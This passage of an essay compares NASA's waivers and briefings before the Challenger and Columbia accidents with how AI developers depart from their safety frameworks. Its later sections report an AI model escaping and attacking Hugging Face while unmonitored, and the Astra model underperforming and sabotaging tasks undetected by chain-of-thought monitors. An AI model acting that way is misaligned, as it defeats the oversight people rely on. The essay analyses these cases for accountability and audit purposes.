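| 61-B | 26 November | Erosion in both nozzle joints; gas past the primary ring in one |
| 61-C | 12 January 1986 | Erosion in one nozzle joint and one field joint; gas past the primary ring in the other nozzle joint |

On 61-B and 61-C, gas again got past a primary ring in a nozzle joint that had passed the 200-pound check. The damage was much less severe than on 51-B, so managers could describe it as within their experience. Richard Feynman asked why a fault that had stayed small on one flight could not be bigger on the next. Mulloy gave him the physical argument about the jet and said tests supported it. He admitted he had not known how much the measurements behind the calculation varied.

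A constraint could stop a launch. After STS-8 came back in 1983 with severe erosion of a nozzle, some people wanted to fly STS-9 with the nozzles it already had, but Mulloy refused. NASA rolled the vehicle back from the pad and replaced part of a booster, and the flight left about two months late. Engineers found the cause and could fit hardware without the defect, as the 1980 memo required. No such replacement was ready for the O-rings. A Thiokol supervisor estimated in August 1985 that some of the better long-term fixes would take several years, so following the constraint strictly could have grounded the fleet. Mulloy testified that nobody had suggested to him that they stop flying until they fixed the joint.

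Ride also asked how many other launch constraints managers were waiving, and said she had hoped the answer was one. Wear could not give a number, but he agreed that there were very few and thought nearly all concerned the joints and putty.

### How the problem came to be marked as closed

By December 1985 Marshall wanted to reduce the number of old problems still open. Brian Russell, who worked on the joints at Thiokol, recalled that Marshall staff asked the company in a telephone meeting to close problems that had been open for more than six months. He wrote a memo giving 17 reasons to close the O-ring problems, including test results and planned tests. On 10 December Allan McDonald, who directed the motor project at Thiokol, sent Wear the request to close them. In the same letter, he noted that fully resolving the problem would take some time.

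Rogers asked Russell why he would close a problem that he was still trying to fix. "Because I was asked to do it," Russell said. His colleague Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had warned management that the seals could cost lives, gave a better defense. He called the request a matter of bookkeeping. The company was already following the O-rings through a special task force and the readiness reviews, and he saw no need for a third record. But the task force did not report to the program manager at Level II and had no power to hold a launch.

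Wear and Mulloy said they had rejected the request. Wear wanted to keep the problem in the system in case the project overlooked something. But he never answered McDonald's letter, and he told Feynman that because he had not answered, the system remained as it was. The staff who ran the database had not received a refusal. On 18 December they recorded that the contractor's closure had arrived, and on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, they recorded that the problem was considered closed.

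The quality staff therefore did not raise the constraint at the reviews for 51-L, and nobody initialed a waiver. Mulloy told the Commission that he had still regarded the constraint as in force and had in effect waived it. The Commission found no record of a waiver, so his testimony is the only evidence that he waived the constraint for 51-L.

The error probably did not change the decision. Rogers asked Mulloy whether he would have acted differently on the eve of launch if the constraint had still been in place, and Mulloy said no. But the error removed the last step that required someone to look at the O-rings and sign. Wear's name was still printed in the report's approval space, although he had not approved the closure. Joseph Sutter, another member of the Commission, had been hearing for three months how thoroughly NASA documented its decisions, and he concluded that nobody read the documents.

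### The managers who never heard of it

NASA's problem-reporting rules required projects to take launch constraints to Level II, but this constraint never reached Aldrich or Moore. According to the Commission's chapter on the launch decision, *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, launch director Gene Thomas had not heard of it either. Ride asked Mulloy whether he had ever said at the higher-level reviews that he had waived a constraint on the nozzle joint. He said he had covered the recurring concern, but never in those words.

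Marshall described the 51-B failure to the headquarters review for 51-F on 2 July. The constraint entered the database eight days later, so the reviewers could not have seen the entry. Marshall presented the higher leak-check pressure as the fix. It did not mention that the erosion was more than twice the latest prediction, which had dropped to 0.070 inch. The Commission found no reference to the constraint or its waivers in the briefing papers for any later review.

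Anomaly reporting also failed to bring the O-ring erosion to Level II's attention. Projects had to log every flight anomaly and close it formally through Aldrich's office. Aldrich went back through the files after the accident and found that the booster project had sent him no anomaly reports because it had not classed the erosion as an anomaly. But Mulloy testified that his project had treated the erosion as an anomaly.

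Even at Thiokol, Russell and McDonald said they had not known that Marshall had placed a formal constraint on this problem, which was supposed to stop launches. The company's own letters cited the number of the report that contained the constraint. Both men did know about the damaged rings and were working on them.

### Whether the managers broke the rules

The Commission concluded that the waivers had come "at the expense of flight safety." In its view, NASA's communication failed because Marshall tended to keep its problems internal, and its judgment failed because managers accepted growing damage after earlier flights had survived it. The Commission also found that no system required every level of management to consider constraints and their waivers. NASA did require notice to Level II, but a launch could proceed without it.

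The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the same records and came to a different view in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find managers who broke rules to keep to a schedule, but concluded that they had largely followed the rules. In her account, engineers found unexpected damage, analyzed it and found reasons to accept it, and the shuttle flew again. The next damage then looked normal because they had already accepted something like it. She called this the normalization of deviance. On this view, better people in the same jobs might well have made the same decision.

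The constraint on the nozzle joint fits her account well. Mulloy imposed it without being pressed to. He had the analysis redone, changed the leak check and heard a case for each flight. He could even argue that he had met the 1980 standard, because the new check was a real change and he had grounds to think that a ring unable to seal would not reach the pad again. Thiokol's engineers, including some who later opposed the launch of 51-L, had accepted the flights before it.

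Her account fits the field joint less well. Erosion there was a constraint under the 1980 memo and, according to the entry that exempted it, might recur. Mulloy described flying with an "acknowledged chance that there would be a recurrence" as the ordinary procedure, but the memo did not allow this. He was also plainly required to notify Level II, and he did not. The managers followed Marshall's working practice, which had drifted away from the written rules without anyone revising them. Vaughan's description of how that happens is persuasive, but the outcome was still noncompliance, and an auditor could have found it quickly by comparing the memo with the 1984 entry.

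Senior people's ignorance of the problem, which the Commission treated as the main trouble, also doesn't fully explain why flights continued. On 19 August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters in detail on every case of O-ring erosion, then recommended that flights continue while work on a fix sped up. Headquarters agreed, although the Commission thought the history was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. Telling headquarters about the erosion was not enough when the same people said it was safe to fly. Mentioning the "constraint" might have made a difference, because headquarters would have learned that the project's own rules called for a halt.

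### The foam of 2002

NASA had another chance to use the distinction in October 2002, when a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of STS-112 during the climb and dented part of a booster. The foam came from the bipod ramp, a wedge near the strut that held the Orbiter's nose to the tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the program had classed every earlier known loss of foam from this place as an in-flight anomaly, which required managers to resolve the problem or justify flying before the next launch. This time they gave the tank project an action item, which assigned it to find the cause and propose a fix.

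The answer was due after the scheduled launch of the next flight, STS-113. At the readiness review for that flight, the tank project argued that nothing about the foam had changed and that no earlier foam loss had endangered a Shuttle. STS-113 flew safely in November. Managers then moved the deadline again, to February 2003, and Columbia lifted off in January, before the question was answered. Foam from the same part of the tank broke Columbia's wing. While the crew was in orbit, Linda Ham, who led the team managing the flight, reread the argument used for STS-113 and called it "lousy" in an email.

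An action item gives a person a deadline but does not change the launch date. NASA had already seen that this could achieve little. After a ring charred on flight 41-B, headquarters sent Mulloy an action item in April 1984 for a formal review of the booster seals. Thiokol was due to finish the work by 30 May, but the full answer came only at the headquarters briefing in August 1985, and eight Shuttles flew in the meantime.

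The 1985 launch constraint was stronger than an action item that does not hold the launch, because someone had to bring a reason for lifting it to each review. But one manager lifted it every time, so it had no more effect on the schedule than the action item would have.

### What a usable waiver contains

Launching with a known problem is sometimes the right decision, because the fault may be minor or the fix may be riskier than the flight. An AI developer may likewise have good reason to release a model with a flaw its testers have found. The waiver must then show someone who wasn't involved what the approver set aside and why. For each of the six parts such a waiver needs, the table compares Marshall's practice in 1985 with what a stricter O-ring waiver could have included.

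| Part | Marshall's practice in 1985 | A stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | A note that the problem was not a constraint for this flight | The words of the 1980 memo, and an admission that erosion may recur |
| The evidence | Leak checks, erosion tests and a calculated maximum | The same, with the error range of the calculation and the count of damaged joints at each pressure |
| The scope | Nozzle joints on named flights | Every joint that relies on the same analysis, within the temperatures already flown |
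| The expiry | One flight, renewable without limit | One flight, void if gas passes a primary ring again; a second renewal goes to a higher level |
| The approver | Mulloy, who had imposed the constraint and answered for the boosters' readiness | An engineer outside the booster project |
| Notice upward | None that used the word "constraint" | One page to Aldrich and Moore, who must acknowledge it before launch |

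Marshall came closer to getting expiry right than any other part of the waiver process. Each waiver lasted for one flight, so on paper the managers reconsidered the problem six times. But the sixth renewal was no harder to get than the first, so the repetition made the problem look familiar. With a limit on renewals, the same series of flights would have been a reason for alarm.

An outside approver might have refused. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, told the Commission that if he had known in 1982 that the joint lacked a dependable backup, he would have insisted on a design change immediately. This is easier to say after an accident, but Silveira, unlike Mulloy, was not responsible for delivering boosters on time.

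Aldrich could have read every waived launch constraint before each flight, because by Wear's own estimate there were very few of them. The usual objection to sending every waiver upward, that senior managers would get too many to read, therefore has little force here. It would be a fair objection for ordinary problem reports, since the Critical Items List had thousands of items.

Closing a problem needs the same safeguards as waiving it, since a closed problem no longer needs a waiver. In December 1985, a contractor's letter and a database entry were enough to close the problem. If the system had required Wear's signature for the closure, the constraint would have been on the list when the reviewers met for 51-L, and someone would have had to initial it.

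## Departing from the rules through exception clauses in AI safety frameworks

When Mulloy waived the 1985 launch constraint, the rule stayed in force, so investigators could later compare the waiver with it. Besides granting a waiver, an AI developer can use an exception already written into its safety framework or rewrite the framework. Either of these last two options keeps the company in compliance with its own rules on paper and makes the departure harder to find afterwards.

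Suppose a framework requires three outside groups to test every model, and one drops out a week before launch. If the company waives the rule once, it releases the model with two sets of results and writes a dated note explaining why. An auditor can compare the note with the rule and count the company's other waivers. If the framework already allows a launch when a tester is unavailable, the company has complied with it and might not record anything, so the auditor needs proof that the tester was unavailable. If the company changes the rule to require only two groups, the launch complies with the current rule, and only the old version or a log of changes would show that it would have broken the rule a week earlier.

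### OpenAI's exception for competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an exception for cases where another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability, on three conditions:

- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
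- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that attackers will use whichever model is easiest to misuse. Once a rival offers a dangerous ability with few safeguards, strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm but still hinder legitimate users.

The third condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, but it only requires OpenAI to do better than the other company. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stop 80. OpenAI could let its figure fall to 85 and still be more protective, although 15 times as many dangerous requests would get through. The first condition might prevent this, but the framework does not explain how to measure overall risk. A company can also argue that it adds little risk whenever someone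 else has already released something worse.

The public acknowledgment is the clause's best feature because it leaves a record outside the company. But the clause has no expiry date, so OpenAI would not have to restore its own requirements if the rival improved its safeguards or withdrew its model.

Competitors can also affect a release without any announcement. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group is to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. This includes rivals' models and any public evidence of how well they are protected. The group could therefore accept a weaker safeguard because a similar model is already available, without anyone having to treat this as a use of the exception. An auditor would need to see the group's internal reasoning to find out whether this had happened.

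OpenAI does not appear to have used the competitor clause for Astra. When OpenAI announced that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release, it relied on tests of those safeguards and did not compare them with another developer's.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge and other companies' clauses

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had a similar exception. It let the company lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the United States government to regulate. Apart from that exception, the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place.

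Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer stop development for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Such leads are rare in a close race, so the old exception to pausing now applies in most cases. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether Anthropic has such a lead, because they don't know how capable each company's unreleased models are.

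The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also commits the company to publishing safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, such as the August report that raised its misalignment rating. Readers get more information than they did under the old pledge, but less assurance that bad news in a report will stop anything.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI allowed for flexibility in other ways in their 2025 frameworks, which they may have revised since. Google DeepMind's February version recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, on the grounds that they do little good unless most developers adopt them, and said that whether the company adopted them would depend partly on what others did. Meta's thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A model that offered attackers nothing beyond what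 a rival's product already did might therefore fall below the threshold, and Meta would not need an exception to release it. xAI's August version allowed the company to release a model despite a high risk of misuse if the expected benefits were greater, for example because the model helped cyber defenders more than attackers.

OpenAI's clause is the easiest of these to audit because using it requires a public statement. A company that applies Meta's definition or xAI's weighing of benefits can reach the same result within an ordinary risk assessment.

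### Did OpenAI halt work on Astra?

The strictest rule in OpenAI's framework applies to models at the Critical level. The company is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework gives pages of examples for the High standard but none for the Critical one. OpenAI had no Critical models when it published this version in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework before it had one.

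Astra reached that level first. OpenAI could not rule this out on 7 August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused, while some training and testing continued under stricter security. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. On 1 September, two days before release, it confirmed that Astra had reached the level.

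OpenAI can argue that it complied because the duty to halt began only with the formal finding on 1 September, and by then the company had specified what a Critical model needs. Its announcement that day described protections against both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself.

A critic could reply that the doubt on 7 August was enough. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, as a safety margin. For the same reason, it applied its strictest security rules to Astra from August. Also, a description of one model's safeguards is not a standard that anyone could apply to the next model.

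Neither reading is unreasonable. But the posts of 18 August and 1 September don't mention the halt rule, so it is unclear from them whether OpenAI thought it had satisfied the rule, waived it or no longer needed it. OpenAI could have answered the question in one paragraph dated before the training run restarted.

In the August post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its framework to cover safeguards in both training and deployment. On 28 September, it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, and it does not appear to have published the rewrite by early December. The April 2025 text therefore seems to remain in force, although the company now also follows rules that appear only in its posts.

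Some of those rules are stricter than the framework. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, OpenAI mainly monitored the workloads it considered most dangerous. Constantin reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped and attacked Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated the model. Monitoring was not meant to cover every run, so nobody had to request an exception to leave that model unmonitored.

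### Documented departures

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not fully followed its own policy in the policy's first year. It had completed one set of tests three days late, and some tests had not used basic prompting methods that bring out more of a model's ability. The company considered the risk minimal. Nobody had approved these lapses in advance, so they were breaches that Anthropic found afterwards rather than waivers. Anthropic was judging its own conduct, but outsiders would probably not have learned of the late tests without the disclosure.

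OpenAI's rules don't clearly require the same openness. The Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a suspected violation and commits the company to investigating and correcting it. The Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI to a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed the European Union's code of practice. Neither document commits OpenAI to telling the public what went wrong.

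In May 2025, Anthropic rewrote a rule in its safety policy. The policy set numbered levels of protection, and level 3 included security meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. Under a new version from 14 May, level 3 security did not have to resist sophisticated insiders, including employees with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. On 22 May, Anthropic activated level 3 for a new model, Claude Opus 4.

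Stopping a trusted employee is much harder than stopping an outside criminal, and the narrower standard may have described Anthropic's security more accurately. But Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before activating it, and could then report that it met the standard in full. If it had kept the old wording and waived the requirement covering insiders, readers would have seen one unmet requirement and could have asked when Anthropic would meet it.

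xAI missed a deadline. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a finished version within three months, but did not publish one until August.

Another dispute arose from ambiguous wording. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability. But the accompanying risk description refers to cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without direction. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards. OpenAI denied this but acknowledged that the wording was unclear. It interpreted the requirement as applying only to models that also had long-range autonomy, an interpretation under which it needed no waiver or exception.

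The table compares these cases with the two Shuttle waivers.

| Rule | Departure | Approver | Reason given | Expiry | Place of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA: nearly every subsystem must be at least fail-safe | March 1983: fly a booster joint without a dependable backup seal | Michael Weeks at headquarters, after Marshall and Level II | Similarity to the Titan joint; tests of the first seal | None | Waiver and Critical Items List |
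| NASA: resolve a launch constraint or show that the problem will not recur | July 1985 onward: fly with O-ring erosion unresolved | Lawrence Mulloy | New leak check; calculated limit on erosion | One flight, renewed each time | Initials on a problem report; none for 51-L |
| Anthropic: test on schedule and bring out a model's full ability | Disclosed October 2024: late and incomplete tests | None; found afterwards | Company judged the risk minimal | Not applicable | Announcement of the revised policy |
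| Anthropic: level 3 security against theft of weights | May 2025: sophisticated insiders excluded | The board, under the policy's amendment procedure | Narrower set of attackers | None; permanent change | Revised policy |
| xAI: finish its framework within three months | 2025: published about three months late | Not public | Not public | Ended on publication | Dates of the two versions |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | February 2026: pledge dropped | The board, under the same procedure | Little benefit in pausing alone while rivals continue | None; permanent change | Version 3.0 |
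| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards for High cyber capability | February 2026 (disputed): requirement not applied to GPT-5.3-Codex | Not public | Company read the rule as not applying | Not applicable | System card and press reports |
| OpenAI: halt development at Critical until it has specified safeguards | August 2026 (possible): some Astra work continued | Not public | Stricter controls in place | Not public | Company posts |

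Both NASA entries name the person who approved the departure. None of the AI entries does, although Anthropic's policy assigns changes to its board. NASA's record on expiry is worse than it looks, because the 1983 waiver had no end date and Mulloy could renew the 1985 one indefinitely. The permanent changes can't expire. If Anthropic's security against insiders improves, its staff will have no open waiver as a reminder to put insiders back into the standard.

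### When breaking a framework breaks the law

Safety frameworks were voluntary until 1 January 2026, when California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, began requiring large developers to publish one and follow it. The statute also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their framework. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

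It therefore matters that OpenAI chose its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 as its legal framework. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The two documents describe the highest level of cyber capability in almost the same words, but only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development at that level. The Frontier Governance Framework lets OpenAI continue developing a model and using it internally if the company judges the residual risk acceptable.

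OpenAI's most demanding promise is thus in its Preparedness Framework, which it does not present as its framework under SB 53. Breaking the promise would not automatically violate the duty to follow the SB 53 framework. A court might still read the two documents together, since the SB 53 framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs releases. Falsely claiming in public to have kept the promise could also separately violate the ban on misleading statements.

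SB 53 requires developers to follow their current frameworks but does not set a minimum for how strict those frameworks must be, so a developer can weaken its own. It must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A developer could therefore relax a rule, release a model under the new rule the next day, and tell the public almost a month later.

The AI Act is binding law in the European Union. The code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the act's duties on general-purpose models. OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to write a framework, apply it and keep it up to date. A company that ignores its framework breaks its commitment under the code, but it can be fined only if it also breaks the act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the act's duties on general-purpose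 models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

As of early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 or the European rules for breaking a published framework appears to have become public. The closest case is the lawsuit California filed against OpenAI on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law, an older statute against unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices.

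These claims could cover promises that SB 53 does not. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta calls OpenAI's assurances about safety and security deceptive. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. If the court agrees, a company could face consequences for a misleading safety promise in a blog post, even if the promise does not appear in the framework SB 53 requires. OpenAI answered that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

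### Flexibility and its critics

Developers have a good argument for changing their rules, because the science of testing AI models is young and some early rules were bad. OpenAI's first framework had testers check safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model. The company later called this approach flawed because a low score doesn't show which safeguard worked or how much effort it would take to defeat it. The 2025 version requires evidence for each safeguard separately.

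The other argument concerns competition. If a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the careless one can still build the dangerous capability, and the careful one has less influence over how people use it. Anthropic's old pledge would have required it to bear the burden of stopping even if that did little to make the world safer. A developer that expects to break such a promise may do better to withdraw it openly than to leave it in place.

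Critics answer that a company writes a rule in advance because it expects pressure later. If it can change the rule when the pressure arrives, the rule constrains it only when following the rule would have been easy anyway. Under OpenAI's framework, the official who decides on releases also decides whether to change the rules, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse those decisions.

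Rewrites can also remove a danger from the process. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Its first framework had set a Critical threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI argued that the danger did not fit its new criteria and that much of the solution had to come from society. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that the need for a wider response did not excuse OpenAI from doing its part. A waiver for one model would have left persuasion on the list for the next, but after the rewrite a highly persuasive model no longer triggers anything in the framework.

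The critics are right about timing, but not every revision lets a company avoid a rule. The monitoring rules OpenAI adopted in August made its work slower and more expensive, whereas Anthropic's security change in May 2025 made compliance easier for a model it was about to release. An auditor can tell such cases apart by asking which model was closest to being affected by the rule when the company changed it, and whether that model would have passed under the old text.

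A company could build this check into its framework's amendment procedure. Stricter rules would take effect at once, while weaker ones would apply only to models not yet in training. The company could still release a model that failed the old rule, but only with a waiver listing the approver, the reason and an expiry date. It could then correct a bad rule for future models without hiding that the current one had failed it. Under this procedure, the exclusion of insiders would have remained an open item for Claude Opus 4, with a person responsible for closing it.

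## Briefing the people who decide

The people who approve a launch or a release rarely work through the test data themselves, and instead rely on someone else's summary in charts, slides or a memo. Before each Shuttle accident, engineers described the danger in a written briefing, and the flight went on as planned.

### Eighteen pages become one chart

Flight 51-C lifted off in January 1985 with its O-rings at 53 degrees, the coldest launch up to then, and came back with damage in four joints. A week after launch, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, sent an urgent message asking for a recap of every case of O-ring erosion and the reasons for accepting it. If Thiokol did not have all the answers that day, he wanted the logic on a chart with blanks to fill in.

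According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the version of the answer that Mulloy took to the review at Marshall had 18 pages. Its conclusions were that low temperature had made gas more likely to get past a ring, that the next flight could behave the same way, and that the condition was acceptable. By the headquarters review on 21 February, the 18 pages had become a single chart. It described the erosion as an "acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy" and cited the review of an earlier flight for the reasons.

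The chart left out temperature and relied on a backup that NASA had struck from the Critical Items List more than two years earlier. Whoever made it may not have been dishonest, because people shortening a document naturally keep the conclusion and cut the qualifications. Here the qualification about cold weather was the most useful thing in the 18 pages, and headquarters lost it eleven months before Challenger's last launch.

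### The briefing of 19 August 1985

Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a much fuller account that August, after the seal failure on flight 51-B. It ended with 14 conclusions and recommendations. In the eighth, they described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as "most critical" and urged changes to reduce joint rotation as soon as possible. In the thirteenth, they concluded that "it is safe to continue flying existing design" if crews leak-checked all joints at 200 pounds per square inch, kept the sealing areas clean and squeezed the rings as tightly as the rules required. The four points in between were about gas-flow models, putty and further tests.

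These two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since a part can be critical and still very unlikely to fail. But all three conditions concerned the joint before ignition. The problem that the briefers had called most critical began after ignition, when pressure bent the joint open and the second ring lost contact, so a crew could meet all three conditions without fixing it. The last recommendation was to keep working on the erosion at an "accelerated pace," but it set no date after which flying would no longer be acceptable.

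Marshall also had test results that would have made the danger easier to grasp. In a letter ten days earlier, Brian Russell of Thiokol had reported a bench test in which engineers squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, roughly as the joint moved in flight. At 100 degrees Fahrenheit the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it had not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes. Russell wrote that in flight, the second ring's chance of sealing fell after 170 milliseconds and was slight after 330. None of the 14 points set a minimum temperature for launch.

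According to the briefing, the secondary seal "may not seal the motor." Roger Boisjoly had described the danger more plainly on 31 July, in a memo to Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He wrote that if the 51-B failure happened in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and that the crew would die if it didn't.

The briefers had also settled the main question for their audience, which was whether to keep flying with a joint whose backup might not work, and for how long. Executives at headquarters would have found it harder to agree if the briefers had asked them that directly in the charts.

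### A slide written while Columbia was in orbit

After foam hit Columbia's wing in January 2003, engineers from NASA and its contractors tried to estimate the damage without being able to see it. They used a formula called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will dig into the heat shield's tiles. For this strike, Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, so the engineers had to decide whether to trust the result.

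Boeing's engineers gave their reasons for discounting the prediction on a slide titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Collins quotes the title in *The phluff factor*, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reprinted the whole slide in its report. The table paraphrases the slide from top to bottom.

| Place on the slide | What the engineers wrote | What a manager needed to know |
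|---|---|---|
| Title | Test data indicate conservatism | The formula erred on the safe side in the tests, which did not mean the wing was safe |
| First bullet | They had reviewed the foam tests used to create Crater, along with other test data | How closely those tests resembled this strike |
| Second level | Crater overpredicted penetration of the tile coating "significantly" | By how much |
| Third level | The speed needed to break the coating varies with the size of the foam, for example 200 feet per second for 3 cubic inches | The speed for a piece as large as this one |
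| Third level | Soft foam needs "significant" energy to get through the hard coating; tests show that it can, with enough mass and speed | Whether this piece had enough |
| Third level | Once through, it can do "significant" damage, and minor variations in energy can cause "significant" tile damage | The formula's safety margin might disappear |
| Last two lines | The flight condition was "significantly" outside the test database: 1,920 cubic inches against 3 | The tests could not support the title |

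The piece of foam had 640 times the volume of the test pieces. The engineers had evidence that the Crater formula exaggerated the damage from small pieces, but no evidence about a piece this big. A manager who read only the slide's title would have thought the team had checked the formula and found a comfortable margin. An accurate title would have been "Our tests cannot predict damage from foam this large." The slide also dealt only with tile, whereas the hole that destroyed Columbia was in a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing.

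### Edward Tufte's analysis and its critics

Edward Tufte, a Yale professor who writes about the display of data, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the flight's briefings soon after the accident, according to an article reposted by The Cynefin Co. His best-known analysis, *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science*, points out that this slide uses "significant" or "significantly" five times with very different meanings. One refers to an error in a calibration test, another to damage that could kill the crew, and a third to a 640-fold difference in size. Tufte also objects that the slide arranges eleven short phrases in six levels of hierarchy and puts the most important comparison near the bottom. Stanford Magazine's *Elemental Evidence* reports his broader claim that the presentation obscured how little the engineers knew and so reassured officials that the crew did not need rescuing.

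Tufte analyzed three of the flight's slide presentations for the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, according to Hart Energy. The Board agreed with him and thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realizing it was about a threat to life. It also criticized NASA's "endemic use of PowerPoint briefing slides instead of technical papers." NASA officials had given the Board itself slides when it expected reports.

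A contributor to Design Observer (2003) complained that Tufte was again blaming an accident on bad information design. Tufte's reputation rested largely on his study of the charts that Thiokol's engineers used on the eve of Challenger's launch.

The Board's account of the flight supports part of this complaint. On 24 January the engineers briefed Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room, and he gave the Mission Management Team a spoken summary of their findings. He mentioned a lot of uncertainty and possible tile damage, but said the analysis did not show heat burning through. Linda Ham, who led the team, treated this as something to repair after landing. A tidier slide would not have helped managers who were listening to a summary. But McCormack also left out the fact buried in the slide, that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the tests, so the managers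 did not hear it.

The slide's title was also the engineers' conclusion, and if they believed it, a clearer slide would only have stated their mistake more clearly. A written report might have helped more, because writing it might have changed their judgment. It is hard to write "Crater is conservative, although we have never tested it on foam remotely this large" without noticing that the second half undermines the first.

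NASA kept using slides, and in 2005 the Return to Flight Task Group, which reviewed the agency's preparations for flying again, made the same criticism as the Board. In 2006 Tufte obtained the slides on foam from the flight readiness review for Discovery. He judged about ten of the 33 to be effectively empty, and photographs of the foam had no scale to show its size. Yet after reading other public documents on the flight, he considered the decision to launch reasonable and wrote that he would have voted for it. Bad slides can accompany a sound decision, so they give an auditor a reason to check the underlying analysis but don't establish that it is flawed.

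Tufte proposed a replacement when he reviewed NASA's probabilistic risk work. He advised the analysts to put every risk on one large sheet, in order, with a column explaining the basis for each estimate. He also pointed out that the risk model left out bad analysis and decisions on the ground, which by his rough estimate accounted for about 1.3 of the two Shuttle losses.

### The GPT-6 Astra system card

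OpenAI's equivalents of these briefings are its internal Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report. Outsiders do not normally see these, but they do get the system card, which OpenAI writes for customers, researchers and journalists as well as for anyone checking its decision. The card usually comes out on the day of release, after the company has made that decision, so a clear card does not prove that the executives had a clear briefing. It is still the best evidence available, and the Columbia slide suggests checking the card's length, where the worst news appears, whether the summary matches the body, and whether the company explains the limits of its tests.

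OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on 3 September. With the appendices OpenAI added later that month, it is roughly 40,000 words long and takes about three hours to read. Most readers will stop at the seven-point summary at the front, so the summary has to include the warnings.

It includes the main one in its fifth point, which begins with the finding that Astra's "monitorability has decreased" compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI watches for misbehavior partly by having monitors read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers or acts. Astra has more control over those notes than Sol had and is less likely to put anything incriminating in them. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it could sometimes complete certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found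 no sign of hidden messages in the notes and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

This is far better than a warning in small type at the bottom of a slide, and readers found it. *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026), written for eWeek the day after release, led with the loss of visibility into the model's reasoning. But the summary doesn't connect its points well. In the fourth, OpenAI describes monitoring as an extra layer of protection against misaligned behavior and says it now monitors all outside use of the model with tools. The fifth gives evidence that the model could get around this kind of protection. OpenAI leaves readers to work out how much the fifth point weakens the fourth, much as the August 1985 briefing left headquarters to reconcile "most critical" with "safe to continue flying." As one reason for reassurance, OpenAI reports that Astra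 broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in its alignment tests.

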